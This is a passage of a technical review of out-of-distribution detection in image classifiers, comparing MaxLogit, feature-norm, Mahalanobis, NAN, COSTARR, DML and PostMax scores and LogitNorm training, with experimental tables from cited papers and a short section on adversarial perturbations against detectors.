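Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from their hypothesis. The first was that MaxLogit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance. MaxLogit uses the features that the classifier has found relevant to each class, while the Mahalanobis distance weighs the features the same way for every class. The table gives AUROC.

| Dataset | Known / novel classes | MaxLogit | MSP | Mahalanobis |
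|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 88.3% | 87.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 75.7% | 72.6% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 81.4% | 78.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, distant novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 81.8% | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, similar novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 73.2% | 71.8% | 51.5% |

Other tests gave different results. Park and colleagues, who took most of their unfamiliar images from other datasets, measured an average AUROC of 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, against 86.8% for MaxLogit. On ImageNet the two were almost equal. Newer variants of the distance also beat MaxLogit on the mislabelled ImageNet images of Rozumnyi and colleagues. Whether the first prediction holds therefore depends on the version of the distance and on the test images.

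The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would cause false alarms. Replacing the known PASCAL images with their blurred copies lowered the AUROC against novel images from 67% to 54%, close to chance.

The third was that training on additional classes would improve detection by producing more informative features. The researchers chose 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as novel, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on these plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the score was the largest logit among the 10 known classes. The additional classes raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, averaged over five random choices of classes. The average activation on known images rose from 0.34 to 0.51, and some features became more specialised, responding to only a few images.

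The second and third results support the hypothesis but do not favour it over the training account, because a blurred object is also a hard example and adding 80 classes may simply improve the classifier.

Dietterich and Guyer also describe cases in which they would expect a familiarity detector to fail. If a photograph contains both a dog and an unknown object, the dog activates all the usual features and the score stays high. They suggest first locating the objects and then scoring each one separately. They expect that an attacker could easily hide a new object by making small pixel changes that raise one logit.

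### What else the features contain

A network may be unable to represent patterns that its training images lack. Dietterich and Guyer compare this with an experiment by Blakemore and Cooper (1970), who raised kittens among either vertical or horizontal lines. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

Feature vectors hold more information about novelty than MaxLogit extracts. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a test in which a ResNet-34 learned only the known classes. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then learned to separate known from novel images using the network's feature vectors. On held-out images, the forest had an AUROC of 90.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.6% for MaxLogit. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 78.9% and 71.7%. Because the forest had trained on labelled examples of the novel classes it had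 to detect, its scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a real detector could achieve.

Rabinowitz and colleagues propose the attenuation hypothesis to explain this loss of information. Each class gives many features a weight close to zero, so those features barely affect the class's logit, even when their values are unusual. For one ImageNet class in Hiera-H, a large network, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the most confident unknown ones. The two groups' feature vectors differed clearly, but mostly in features with small weights.

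The COSTARR score joins the features h_j and the products w_kj h_j into a single vector. It measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the average for the predicted class, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by a rescaled MaxLogit. The table shows the area under the OSCR curve, which also accounts for whether known images get the right label. The unknown images come from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet objects.

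| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| MSP | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Similarity of products only | 36.5% | 80.7% |
| Similarity of features only | 68.1% | 80.9% |
| Full COSTARR | 69.9% | 81.2% |

The two partial versions also choose the class by similarity instead of by logit, so their scores partly reflect how well they classify. The feature vector alone gives most of the gain over MaxLogit, which supports the claim that small weights hide useful information. The evidence for combining features and products is weaker, especially for Hiera-H, where combining them adds only 0.3 points.

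### A classifier hidden in the layer

Park and colleagues explain the feature norm, which they measure as the sum of the absolute activations, ‖h‖₁, instead of the Euclidean length. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, this sum equals the largest logit of a second classifier hidden in the same layer.

Replacing each positive weight in the last layer with 1 and every other weight with −1 gives the hidden classifier. In the three-class example, the cat's weights (1.5, 0.5) become (1, 1), the dog's (1, 0) become (1, −1) and the truck's (−0.5, 0.5) become (−1, 1). For h = (3, 1), the new logits are 4, 2 and −2. The prediction is still "cat", and its logit equals ‖h‖₁ = 3 + 1 = 4 because both active features have positive weights for the cat. If one of them had a negative weight, the logit would be lower than the norm.

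Training tends to produce this agreement because it gives positive weights to features that are active for the correct class. The argument also applies to earlier layers, where the effective weights combine those of all later layers and depend on the input. Park and colleagues tested the argument in a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and the gap between their top logits and the norms shrank.

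If the norm is a classifier's confidence, it should separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs for the same reason that other confidence scores do. However, the proof assumes rather than explains that the hidden classifier has low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. This assumption is based on earlier theory, which also holds only under certain conditions.

The theorem does make a prediction that the other accounts do not make so clearly. It holds for any set of labels, so the norm should detect unfamiliar inputs even if the labels are meaningless. Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of label:

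| Labels | Separates training images from unfamiliar ones | Carries over to new familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classes | yes | yes |
| A separate class for each image | yes | no |
| The same, with altered copies of each image | yes | yes |
| Two classes assigned at random | yes | no |
| One class for all images | no | nothing to carry over |

With random labels, the norm can be used to identify only the images the network has memorised. For it to work on new images of familiar kinds, the images in each class must be related. The last row is also a problem for a simple version of the training account, because although longer features could still lower the loss, a network can give every input the same answer without learning features that distinguish between inputs.

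Features can also grow longer when the loss does not depend on their length. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn without labels by giving two altered copies of an image similar output vectors. The loss compares only the directions of the vectors, so its gradient is at right angles to each vector, and a step along it makes the vector longer. For example, a step of length 1 changes a vector's length from 5 to √26, or about 5.1. Vectors that receive more updates should therefore become longer, and in a simulation the most common classes ended up with the longest vectors.

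This argument is only approximate, because real training changes the network's weights rather than the output vectors directly, but measurements are consistent with it. Draganov and colleagues trained two kinds of self-supervised network on CIFAR-10 and found that the output vectors' norms were slightly lower on CIFAR-10 test images than on the training images, and much lower on CIFAR-100 images. They found the same pattern when they swapped the two datasets.

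### Counting inactive features

A familiar image switches some features on and others off. ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so the norm contains no trace of how many features are off. To include this information, Park and colleagues divide the norm by the number of active features, ‖h‖₀, and call the result the negative-aware norm (NAN):

NAN = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀.

In a ReLU network, the NAN score is the average activation of the active features. If a familiar image has the features (6, 4, 0, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), both sums are 10, so the sum of activations can't separate the images, but their NAN scores are 5 and 2. The Euclidean norms, 7.2 and 4.5, also separate them, because squaring gives more weight to large activations.

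Familiar images seem to produce a few strong activations and unfamiliar images a larger number of weak ones. This would explain why familiar images have fewer active features under NAN, which counts every activation above zero, but more in the work of Dietterich and Guyer, who counted only activations above a threshold such as 1.

Park and colleagues tested NAN on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted. KNN measures the distance to the nearest stored training images.

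| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 50.1% | 90.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxLogit | 90.1% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |
| Norm, ‖h‖₁ | 58.0% | 95.2% | 92.4% | 43.0% |
| KNN | 90.3% | 44.4% | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| NAN | 92.3% | 31.6% | 95.0% | 30.1% |
| NAN with KNN | 93.0% | 29.3% | 95.8% | 25.1% |

NAN needs no class weights, labels or stored images. It also works on networks trained without labels, with an average AUROC of 87.6% on ImageNet. It is weakest on images of textures, where its AUROC on the ordinary ImageNet network was 88.1%, against 95.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. The NAN paper attributes this to overconfidence on inputs very different from the training data, which also affects other confidence scores.

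The plain norm is close to useless on ImageNet, although MaxLogit has an AUROC of 90% on the same network. Most of MaxLogit's success there must come from something the sum of activations misses, such as the direction of h or the strength of its largest activations. These features were trained with a contrastive loss and the classification layer was added afterwards, so cross-entropy did not shape the feature lengths as it did in Vaze and colleagues' experiment. On CIFAR-10, the plain norm scored more than five points higher than MaxLogit.

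### Norms in earlier layers

Unfamiliar inputs may lose length gradually as they pass through the network. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that a trained layer responds strongly to only a limited set of directions in its input, and that familiar inputs mostly lie along these. Suppose a layer keeps the first of two numbers and drops the second. A familiar input (5, 0) and an unfamiliar input (3, 4) both have length 5, but the layer turns them into 5 and 3. If this happens over many layers, little of the unfamiliar input's signal reaches the output, which then depends mainly on the network's constants.

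Kang and colleagues measured this in small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by rotating the digits and adding noise to the photographs. The more they distorted the images, the weaker the signals in the later layers became and the less the features aligned with the directions those layers respond to. Setting the features in a late layer to zero gave an output close to the overall class frequencies. A pure-noise input should therefore get nearly equal probabilities if the classes are equally common.

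They also proved a version of this for deep ReLU networks with two classes, in which each layer responds to almost a single direction. The proof covers inputs of limited size, so it does not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues about inputs scaled up without limit. The researchers found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network. Most of their experiments changed the appearance of known classes instead of introducing new ones.

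Park and colleagues found better detection in deeper layers, as expected if features shrink at every layer. But Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) report in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the last block of layers can separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs less well than an earlier one. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block but only weakly activated the one before it.

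Their method chooses a network block without using unfamiliar data. It cuts each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffles the pieces, which destroys the object but keeps its colours and textures. For each block, the method computes a norm by taking the Euclidean length of the positive activations in each channel of the block's output and averaging over the channels. It divides the norm for the original image by the norm for the shuffled one, then averages this ratio over the training set. The block with the highest average ratio supplies the score.

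The table gives the mean FPR95.

| Network | Chosen block | MSP | Energy (L) | Norm of chosen block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | second to last | 50.6% | 29.7% | 25.7% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | second to last | 41.5% | 28.7% | 13.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | third to last | 64.8% | 46.5% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | second to last | 67.0% | 58.4% | 35.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | last | 68.8% | 53.5% | 27.6% |
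| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | last | 68.1% | 61.6% | 35.6% |

The averages combine very different results across test sets. With the ResNet-18, the chosen norm accepted 7.1% of house numbers but 62.5% of Places photographs, and MSP accepted slightly fewer of the Places photographs. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to visual detail. Early layers respond to edges, so a plain house number activates them weakly and a cluttered room activates them strongly, whether or not the network was trained on such objects. An earlier block's norm can therefore partly measure how detailed a picture is, and it will do best on test sets of simple images.

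Yu and colleagues also replaced ‖h‖ in the logit formula with the norm of the chosen block, leaving the angles and class weights unchanged. In the ResNet-18, this lowered FPR95 from 50.6% to 35.6% for MSP and from 29.7% to 17.6% for energy.

### Comparing the explanations

The explanations overlap, but each leads to predictions of its own:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training lengthens correctly classified features | Known features grow more than unknown ones | Confirmed on CIFAR-10 |
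| | New classes behave like hard known examples | Not shown by the average norms |
| Familiar features are missing | Hiding a known object causes false alarms | Confirmed with blurred objects |
| | MaxLogit beats the Mahalanobis distance | Mixed |
| The norm is a hidden classifier's confidence | Any labels work if there is more than one class | Confirmed, but only related labels carry over to new images |
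| Layers weaken unfamiliar signals | The difference grows with depth | Confirmed for noise and rotation, mixed for other images |

The familiarity hypothesis is the only one of the four that directly involves the class weights, and so the direction of h as well as its length. It therefore best fits the ImageNet network, in which MaxLogit worked and the plain norm did not. It fits less well with the CIFAR-10 network in which the norm did better than MaxLogit, because the norm also counts features that are irrelevant to the predicted class. The hidden-classifier account is consistent with that result but does not predict which score will be better.

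A further test would compare the feature lengths of misclassified images from known classes with those of images from new classes. If the training account is right, both should be short. Under the familiarity hypothesis, a misclassified image can have long features, for example when a dog sits in a boat and the network recognises the boat. None of the four explanations accounts well for networks that produce longer features for unfamiliar images, as *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found for NINCO images in several ImageNet models.

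## Checking whether feature norm is a reliable signal in a given network

MaxLogit treats a long feature vector as evidence that an input is familiar. This is a mistake in networks that give unfamiliar images longer feature vectors, as several ImageNet models do for the images in NINCO. An engineer can't tell from a network's accuracy whether it does this, but can find out with a small experiment.

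### A check with held-out classes

The most reliable version of this check requires retraining. The engineer removes some classes from the training data, trains the network as usual on the rest, and treats the removed classes as unfamiliar. The removed classes should resemble the known ones about as closely as the new objects the system is likely to encounter do. If retraining is impractical, the engineer can collect images of classes outside the original list and check that they contain no known objects.

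Pretraining on a larger dataset can make the experiment misleading, because the network may already have seen the held-out classes. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) warn in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* that its features may then separate these classes from the known ones unusually well.

Each test image, known or held-out, gets three scores:

- the feature norm, ‖h‖
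- the largest cosine, max_k cos θ_k
- the product of the two

The product of the feature norm ‖h‖ and the largest cosine ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does if the constants b_k are zero and all class weight vectors have the same length. In other networks, z_max / ‖h‖ can replace the largest cosine, which makes the product equal to MaxLogit. The engineer then computes the AUROC of each score, treating images with higher scores as more familiar.

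| AUROC of the norm alone | Product compared with cosine alone | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above 50% | Better | Use MaxLogit |
| Clearly above 50% | No better | Keep the norm but give it less weight |
| Near 50% | Usually worse | Use the cosine alone |
| Clearly below 50% | Usually worse | Use the cosine alone, since unfamiliar images have longer features |

If the cosine is also close to 50%, the network needs a different kind of detector.

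In the second row, the norm contains some information, but multiplication lets a large norm outweigh a low cosine. For example, a familiar image with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.8 has a product of 8, while an unfamiliar image with a norm of 20 and a cosine of 0.5 has a product of 10.

For a rough calculation, suppose the logarithms of the norm and the cosine are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If the cosine has an AUROC of 82% and the norm 57%, their product has an AUROC of only about 78%, and even the best weighting of the two reaches just over 82%. The norm would need an AUROC of about 65% for the product to match the cosine alone.

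Small differences in AUROC may be due to chance. With 1,000 images in each group, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about one percentage point. A different choice of held-out classes can also change the result, so the experiment is worth repeating with several choices.

### Decoupling MaxLogit

In *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Xiang (2023) measured the norm and the cosine separately in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They trained it with three losses and two kinds of last layer. Focal loss gives more weight to images that are hard to classify, and center loss pulls the features of each class towards their average. A cosine last layer computes each logit as a constant times cos θ_k, so the length of h has no effect on the cross-entropy loss.

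The table gives the mean AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images. DML is the reweighted score that the paper proposes.

| Last layer | Loss | Norm | Cosine | MaxLogit | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 56.9% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Ordinary | Focal | 43.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary | Center | 64.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 76.4% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
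| Cosine | Focal | 69.9% | 90.9% | 83.4% | 89.4% |
| Cosine | Center | 89.9% | 77.4% | 89.6% | 89.9% |

In four of the six networks, MaxLogit did worse than the cosine alone. The third row happens to match the rough calculation, since the norm scored 65% and multiplying by it gave no gain, but in the fourth row the norm scored 76% and the product was still worse than the cosine. The calculation therefore can't replace measuring all three scores.

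DML, short for Decoupling MaxLogit, adds the two parts instead of multiplying them:

DML = λ · (largest cosine) + (feature norm).

DML first divides each part, the norm and the cosine, by its total over a set of familiar images, which puts both on the same scale. The weight of the cosine is λ. With λ = 1, DML ranks images almost as MaxLogit does, as long as both parts are close to their averages. For example, if an image's norm is 10% above average and its cosine is 5% below, the product is 4.5% above average and the sum of the two deviations is 5%. With λ = 3, the cosine's deviation is tripled to −15%, so the sum is −5% and the image scores below average.

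On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, DML raised AUROC from 86.6% to 87.3% and lowered FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted, from 61.2% to 54.7%. In the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, DML did better than MaxLogit on five of the six test sets but worse on cropped scenes from LSUN, where its FPR95 was 60.3%, compared with 42.5% for MaxLogit.

Zhang and Xiang choose λ by testing on random noise, which avoids using real unfamiliar images. This could give the norm too much weight, because noise often produces features with small norms even in networks where natural unfamiliar images produce features with large ones. Choosing λ by testing on held-out classes would be safer.

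The stronger method, DML+, takes the cosine from a network trained with focal loss and the norm from another trained with center loss, both with cosine last layers. It reached an AUROC of 93.2% and an FPR95 of 29.8% on ImageNet. It requires a second network, but that alone does not explain the gain. On CIFAR-10, averaging the logits of two ordinary networks and taking the largest gave a mean AUROC of 91.6%, against 97.1% for DML+.

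*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) computes the cosine between h and each class's average feature vector, instead of the class weights, and reports better detection.

### When unfamiliar features are longer

PostMax, which Cruz and colleagues introduced in 2024, is based on the observation that unfamiliar inputs have larger feature norms in large-scale tests. It divides the largest logit by the feature norm, then uses a statistical model of extreme values to convert the result into a probability.

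Without the constants b_k, the division cancels the norm and leaves the cosine multiplied by the length of the class weights. The ranking is then nearly the same as with the cosine alone. PostMax thus removes a misleading norm, but it does not use a larger norm as evidence of novelty. To do that, it would have to divide by the norm again.

If familiar images have longer features, the same division throws away useful information. Rabinowitz and colleagues make this objection in the COSTARR paper. They found no consistent pattern across earlier results: unfamiliar inputs had longer features in some networks and shorter ones in others, and feature length also differed between known classes.

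PostMax would treat a feature norm of 40 the same way for every class, though it might be normal for buses and much too high for spoons. GHOST (2025) accounts for such differences between classes. It records the mean and standard deviation of every feature for each class on training images. It then lowers a new image's top logit according to how many standard deviations the image's features lie from the means of the predicted class.

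*Mahalanobis++* found long features for NINCO images in models both with and without extra pretraining. Noise and plain-coloured images usually have small feature norms, probably because they contain little variation and activate few features. An engineer who tested a network only on noise could therefore conclude that feature norm is a good signal, even though the opposite is true for photographs.

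Feature norms that help one detector can harm another. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance often accepts plain images because their short features lie close to the class averages. In a Swin transformer, halving the features of all NINCO images made the distance accept every image, and doubling them made it reject every image. MaxLogit would do the opposite, since halving h roughly halves the logits.

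### Large-scale evidence in favour of the norm

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion. They find that "magnitude-aware" scores such as MaxLogit and energy, which depend on the feature norm, are generally more reliable than others on both small and large datasets.

The large-scale tests separate new classes from changes in appearance. For ResNet-50 networks trained with cross-entropy, the mean AUROC on changes in appearance was 75.5% for MSP and 77.9% for MaxLogit. Much of the gain came from artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, where AUROC rose from 80.5% to 86.7%. On new classes, the two methods performed almost equally, with means of 80.68% for MSP and 80.74% for MaxLogit.

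This weakens the case for MaxLogit in most applications, where the system should recognise a sketch of a cat as a cat. Wang and colleagues also propose outlier-aware accuracy, a measure that takes this into account. It counts a success when an accepted image is labelled correctly, or when the classifier would have mislabelled a rejected unfamiliar image. Averaged over thresholds, MSP scored 0.661 and MaxLogit 0.658. MSP also scored slightly higher with both of the other training methods they tested.

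Their evidence on the norm itself is indirect. They plotted features from CIFAR-10 and from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and familiar images lay farther from the origin than unfamiliar ones. But they trained an extra layer to reduce each feature vector to two numbers for plotting. The plots show the lengths of these reduced vectors, and a longer reduced vector does not necessarily mean a longer h.

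### Architecture, pretraining or data

Training can account for a large part of the disagreement. Zhang and Xiang's six networks shared an architecture and a training set, and differed only in the loss and the last layer. Yet on the same unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the norm ranged from 44% to 90%.

Architecture alone doesn't determine how feature norms behave. *Mahalanobis++* compares four vision transformers with the same architecture. In three of them, the feature norms of familiar images varied widely, both between and within classes. In the fourth, trained with a recipe called augreg, they hardly varied. One of the other three, augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg model but was fine-tuned with different settings, including the learning rate and image distortions, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between those two. The comparison covers only familiar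 images, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning also changes which images have larger norms, familiar or unfamiliar ones.

Pretraining does seem to affect how MaxLogit compares with MSP. The paper tested both on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. Grouping the networks by whether their names indicate pretraining on a larger dataset gives a clear split:

| Networks | Number | Mean FPR95, MSP | Mean FPR95, MaxLogit | MaxLogit worse in |
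|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on a larger dataset | 24 | 45.8% | 38.9% | 1 |
| Others | 20 | 61.0% | 61.2% | 10 |

The difference also appears within a single architecture. MaxLogit raised FPR95 from 61.4% to 70.2% in a ConvNeXt-B without the extra pretraining, but lowered it from 41.7% to 37.3% in a pretrained one.

The feature norm probably does not cause this split, because NINCO images tended to have larger feature norms both with and without pretraining. MaxLogit can beat MSP for other reasons, such as when softmax divides a familiar image's probability among similar classes. MaxLogit beating MSP is therefore not enough to show that the norm is helping.

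The choice of data matters too, as the contrast between noise and photographs shows. *Mahalanobis++* attributes the earlier finding of shorter unfamiliar features mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time, but newer work still describes unknown inputs as having smaller feature norms. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) does so, and it also classes MaxLogit, PostMax and GHOST together as magnitude-aware, although MaxLogit rewards a large norm and PostMax divides by it.

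### New classes that resemble known ones

A network can pass the check and still miss some unfamiliar inputs. A new species of mushroom may have nearly all the features of a known edible one, so its norm and cosine are both high. Lang and colleagues call this the familiarity trap.

One benchmark is built from photographs of 10,000 species. In one version, a network trains on 745 bird species, and all other species are grouped by their distance from these on the biological family tree. A new species one step away belongs to the same genus as a known one, while a species five or more steps away is not a bird. The networks train from scratch, so they cannot have been exposed to the new species through pretraining.

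Lang and colleagues compared familiarity scores, such as MaxLogit and MSP, with disagreement among several networks and with the distance to the nearest training image. The best kind of score depended on how similar the new species were to the training species. Familiarity scores outperformed the other two on the most similar species, which were the hardest for every method. The trap is therefore not a reason to replace MaxLogit with either of the other two.

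Penalising features that could identify broad groups, such as a bird's family, during training improved AUROC on similar species by up to 2% in relative terms, and AUPR by up to 7%. The penalty was meant to make the network rely on details specific to each species.

### Inputs altered to change the score

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could easily hide a new object by raising one logit. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on a small network that knew 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Their attacker has full access to the network and can compute how each pixel affects the score. The simplest attack moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction changes the score as desired:

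x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x S),

where S is the score to raise, such as the largest logit. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts the second term. Each pixel has little effect, but thousands of small effects add up.

Before the attacks, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 83%. The table shows what happened when the attacker altered only one of the two groups. The stronger attack takes many small steps instead of one.

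| Attack | AUROC, one step | AUROC, many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of unfamiliar images | 12% | 1% |
| Lower the scores of familiar images | 34% | 6% |

An AUROC of 1% means that almost every unfamiliar image scored higher than almost every familiar one.

The results changed when the attacker altered all images in the same way, without knowing which were familiar. Raising the scores left the AUROC mostly intact because both groups rose, but lowering them destroyed the ranking because familiar images' scores fell more. Even so, most of the images with raised scores would pass a fixed threshold, since their median score was above the 99th percentile of the original scores.

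Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried to use an image's reaction to an attack as a detection score. It reached an AUROC of 81%, slightly below MaxLogit's, and was so closely related to MaxLogit that it seemed to add little. All these results come from one network and one choice of known classes.

### Inputs far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's softmax confidence towards 100%. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit does not avoid the problem. Once the scaled input αx has entered its final linear region, each logit has the form

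z_k = α s_k + t_k,

where s_k and t_k are fixed numbers. The class with the largest slope s_k eventually has the top logit. If that slope is positive, MaxLogit grows without limit.

MaxLogit would fall if all the slopes were negative, but ordinary training tends to leave class weights that sum to nearly zero. If the sum is exactly zero, the slopes also sum to zero, so the largest is positive unless all are zero. A distant input can therefore get a higher MaxLogit than any familiar image.

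The cosine does not grow in this way, but it may also fail to detect the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the cat photograph by 10 also multiplies its features by 10, from (3, 1) to (30, 10), and raises MaxLogit from 5 to 50. The cosine stays at 1, so a detector based on it would still score the scaled image as a perfect match for the cat class.

Real images have a limited pixel range, so the logits can't grow without limit. Many transformers also apply layer normalization just before the last layer, which rescales the features and so limits the logits.

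### Known objects with something added

MaxLogit can also miss an unexpected addition to a familiar object. Suppose the three-class network has a third feature that responds to wheels. Its weight is 0 for cat and dog and 1 for truck. An ordinary cat has the features (3, 1, 0), and a toy cat on wheels has (3, 1, 4).

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | MSP | Norm | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
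| Cat | 5 | 3 | −1 | 87.9% | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| Toy cat on wheels | 5 | 3 | 3 | 78.7% | 5.10 | 0.62 |

MaxLogit is 5 for both images because the cat class has zero weight on the wheel feature. The cosine falls because this extra feature turns h away from the cat's weights. The toy is unfamiliar but has a longer feature vector than the familiar object, so dividing by the norm, as PostMax does, would give the toy a lower score.

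The COSTARR score of Rabinowitz and colleagues, which compares both the features h_j and the products w_kj h_j with class averages, can also detect such additions. Suppose the ordinary cat's combined vector, (3, 1, 0, 4.5, 0.5, 0), is typical of its class. The toy's combined vector is (3, 1, 4, 4.5, 0.5, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.81. The similarity would be 1 with the products alone and 0.62 with the features alone.

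COSTARR rescales this similarity to 0.905 and multiplies it by the rescaled maximum logit, so the toy scores about 10% lower than the ordinary cat. The rescaled logit cannot exceed 1, so an extremely large logit cannot dominate the score.

The effect was larger in the paper's ImageNet example, where known and unknown images had nearly the same average logit. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for known images and 0.369 for unknown images. On NINCO, COSTARR also had a better OSCR than PostMax with two large networks, Hiera-H and ViT-H.

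COSTARR depends on the predicted class being right. If the network mistakes a known dog for a cat, the method compares the dog with the average cat and gives it a low score. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that rejecting such an image may be useful, since its label would have been wrong. In a system meant only to find new kinds of object, the rejection would be a false alarm.

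## Training with logit normalization

MaxLogit and the other detection scores work on a trained network without changing it. Logit normalization, or LogitNorm, changes the training loss so that scaling up all of an image's logits no longer lowers the loss. Wei and colleagues proposed LogitNorm for detecting unfamiliar inputs and found that plain MSP worked much better on networks trained this way.

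### Why the logits keep growing

The photograph of a cat from the three-class example has the logits 5, 3 and −1. Multiplying them all by 2 or 4 leaves the predicted class alone but changes the cross-entropy loss:

| Logits | Logit norm | Confidence in "cat" | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, −1 | 5.9 | 87.9% | 0.129 | 2.13 |
| 10, 6, −2 | 11.8 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 4.02 |
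| 20, 12, −4 | 23.7 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 8.00 |

As with longer features, longer logits lower the loss when the prediction is right and raise it by much more when it is wrong. Mistakes therefore limit the length of the logits early in training. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training mostly pushes the logits to grow longer. This push weakens but does not disappear, because the loss never quite reaches zero.

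Wei and colleagues tracked the logit norm of a Wide ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. The norm rose both for familiar images and for images of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Park and colleagues found that weight decay can shorten the feature vector h during training. The two findings are compatible because larger class weights can also increase the logits.

### The LogitNorm loss

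For an image of class y, LogitNorm replaces cross-entropy with

J(z) = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_k exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖)) ],

where ‖z‖ is the logit norm and τ is a fixed temperature. A training step works as follows:

1. The network computes the logits z as usual.
2. The training code computes their Euclidean length and adds a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero.
3. It divides every logit by this length and by τ, which gives every image a logit vector of length 1/τ.
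4. It applies softmax and cross-entropy to the result and updates the weights. The gradient passes back through the division.

With τ = 0.04, the normalized logits for the cat are 21.1, 12.7 and −4.2, and their length is 25. The loss is the same whether the original logits were 5, 3 and −1 or four times as large.

The division happens only in training. At test time the detector applies softmax to the raw logits, whose length still varies from image to image.

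Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, had already tested the formula on ImageNet as a way to improve accuracy.

Since J(αz) = J(z) for every positive α, the derivative with respect to α is zero. At α = 1 this gives

z · ∇J = 0,

so the gradient is perpendicular to the logit vector. For the cat, with τ = 1 to keep the numbers readable, the gradient is (−0.0457, 0.0832, 0.0212). Multiplying each entry by its logit and adding gives −0.229 + 0.250 − 0.021, which is zero. A small step against the gradient raises the cat logit and lowers the other two, turning the vector without stretching it.

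Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, the LogitNorm loss changes when a constant is added to every logit. Adding 5 to each of the cat's logits leaves the gap between cat and dog at 2 but lengthens the vector from 5.9 to 13.4, so the gap shrinks after normalization and the loss rises. For correctly classified images, the loss therefore pulls the mean logit towards zero, which makes an arbitrary offset less of a concern for MaxLogit. However, the loss does not directly constrain the length of the logit vector, which carries much of the detection signal.

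### Choosing the temperature

The fixed length 1/τ limits how confident the network can be during training. Wei and colleagues prove that, with K classes, the loss is always at least

log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−2/τ)).

With ten classes and τ = 1, the lower bound on the loss is 0.797. The proof sets the correct logit to 1/τ and all the others to −1/τ. That vector is √K times longer than normalization allows, where K is the number of classes, so the true minimum is higher.

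The exact value takes two steps. For a given average of the wrong logits, the loss is lowest when they are all equal, because the exponential function is convex. It then remains to make the correct logit exceed that average by as much as possible. This difference is the dot product of the normalized logits with the vector (1, −1/(K−1), …, −1/(K−1)), whose length is √(K/(K−1)). A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the difference is at most √(K/(K−1))/τ. The minimum loss is therefore

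log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−√(K/(K−1))/τ)).

With ten classes and τ = 1 it is 1.42, which corresponds to a confidence of 24%. Even a perfectly classified training image could never get more. The table shows this ceiling for other temperatures:

| τ | Highest possible confidence, 10 classes | Highest possible confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
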